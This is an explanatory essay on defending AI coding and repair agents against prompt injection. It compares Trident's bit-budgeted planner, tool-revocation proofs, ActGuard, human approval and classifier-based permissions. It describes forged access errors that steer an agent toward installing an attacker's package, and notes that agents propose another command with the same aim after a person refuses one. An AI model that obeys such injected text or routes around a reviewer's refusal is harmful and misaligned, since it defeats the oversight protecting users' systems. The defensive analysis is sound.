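Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue against fixed plans in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* because an investigator rarely knows at the start which log will matter. In their example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and to fix it. The agent learns that the crash happens only in production, so it needs an error log that its original permissions didn't cover. It can tell which program files to examine only after reading that log. Branches in the plan help with a few predictable errors, but nobody can list every possible error in advance. Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents often have to revise both their plans and their permissions as they work.

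Trident is designed to allow such revisions while limiting how much outside text can influence them. Its planning model never reads that text, but can send questions about it to a second model. Some answers must come from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, and conventional software adds up the bits. The planning model can pass on other answers but can't read them. A third model writes the permissions using only trusted material, within limits that an administrator sets.

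If the planner may receive β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback, such as notices that a call failed, then an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

sequences of observable actions, with everything else held fixed. The proof is computer-checked. With both budgets at zero, the attacker has no choice at all. But useful work needs a lot of bits. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model, and even 24 bits would allow about 17 million sequences. The main tests left the budgets too large to stop anything, so their good results came from the sealed answers, the permissions and human review.

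Those results are much better than CaMeL's. *Trident* reports that the system completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject's tasks under attack, and that 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if a user approved every request. One of the four attack styles used a forged access error to suggest a recovery step that served the attacker. This closely resembles a false repair in diagnostic data. With GPT-4.1, each AgentDojo run cost about ten times as much as a run with an undefended agent, and with Sonnet 4.5 it cost nearly three times as much.

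Of the 175 successful attacks, 148 occurred in tasks where the agent's actions depended on outside text, because the attacker's action looked like another requested step. In three of the tasks, the user told the agent only to do whatever a message asked. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intention from the attacker's in such cases. A developer who tells an agent to fix all unresolved errors in Sentry is making a very similar request.

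Another approach is to let the agent investigate freely but take away its dangerous tools once it has read something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this works if the agent never gets the tools back. The proof covers attacks that inject a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes some more complicated attacks, such as those where the model inspects a secret before deciding whether to obey. A repair agent usually opens the logs near the start, so it would lose its repair tools almost immediately and have to hand its proposed repair to someone else.

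Xiang and colleagues prefer to keep the tools and have another model judge each change of plan. The judge would see a structured description of the change, without any text from outsiders. They accept that this guarantees nothing, and aim to make easy attacks fail and hard ones take more effort. *ActGuard* (2026) uses a lighter check. At each step the agent predicts which tools it may need next, and the check compares its next action with that prediction. Both methods should detect a log investigation that turns into a bank transfer. They are less likely to detect a false repair, because investigations often end with installing a package.

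Separating diagnosis from repair probably answers more of the objection than any of these. The search for a cause is open-ended, but a company can still limit the repairs that an agent makes on its own. The agent could read whatever it needed and then choose from a short list of repairs, such as restarting a service or adding capacity, while an engineer handled everything else. A false diagnosis could still cause an unnecessary restart, but it could not introduce the attacker's package. The company would give up automatic repair only for the faults that the list does not cover.

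### Can a person catch a false repair?

Requiring approval leaves the final decision to somebody who knows the system, but the evidence on how well people make that decision is weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

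Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue clearly made them worse, but they missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so asking them less often would solve only part of the problem. An independent repeat would be valuable because Anthropic sells the product and wants customers to let it run for longer. The test also covered dangerous commands in general, and a false repair with an accurate version number and a sensible explanation may be harder for both people and classifiers to catch.

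Human review is difficult partly because the reviewer may see too little to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, an installation command doesn't show that the advice to run it was written in a stranger's username. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

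More approval requests can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who answers five requests with one who is on the three-hundredth and used to clicking "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If an engineer rejects one command in a repair based on a false diagnosis, the agent may soon propose a different command with the same purpose, so the engineer would do better to reject the diagnosis.

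People may review plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, although many of those rejections are probably about taste or scope rather than danger. For a repair agent, this favours asking for approval once, with the diagnosis, the evidence and its source, and the complete repair, over asking repeatedly to run commands.

Trident's results depend heavily on the reviewer. No ReplanInject attack succeeded if the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A reviewer who missed one in ten of those requests would let through at most 0.6% of attacks. If reviewers did as badly as Anthropic's testers, attacks would succeed almost as often as they do when the user approves everything (3.4% to 4.8%). Even that rate is fairly low, because the other limits usually kept the attacker's action from reaching the reviewer.

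### Where official and commercial advice differs

The strictest advice comes from David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. Bilal and colleagues' survey supports letting the agent draft a repair but not apply it unchecked. Meta's rule would let the agent apply the repair if a person approved it or a filter had removed the untrustworthy input. Sentry also relies on human supervision.

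Anthropic, by contrast, now lets a classifier decide on permissions by default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team customers, while large organisations have to turn this on themselves. The company reports that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, and that team and enterprise customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of developer who makes that choice.

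The disagreement is mainly about whether one model should guard another. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. By that standard, a classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands is far too weak. Anthropic compares the classifier with the people it replaces, who stopped 13.6% of them. Both arguments are sound, and together they support using a classifier in place of routine prompts but not in place of narrow credentials or restricted connections. Those limits still apply to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

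The right limit also depends on how quickly a company needs the repair. If the agent has read-only access, an outage at night lasts until an engineer wakes up, reads the report and makes the change. Letting the agent make a short list of permitted repairs removes that delay for the most common faults. Giving it wide powers saves time on unusual faults too, but those are the faults for which a person or a second model will find it hardest to tell a strange but correct repair from one planted by an attacker.
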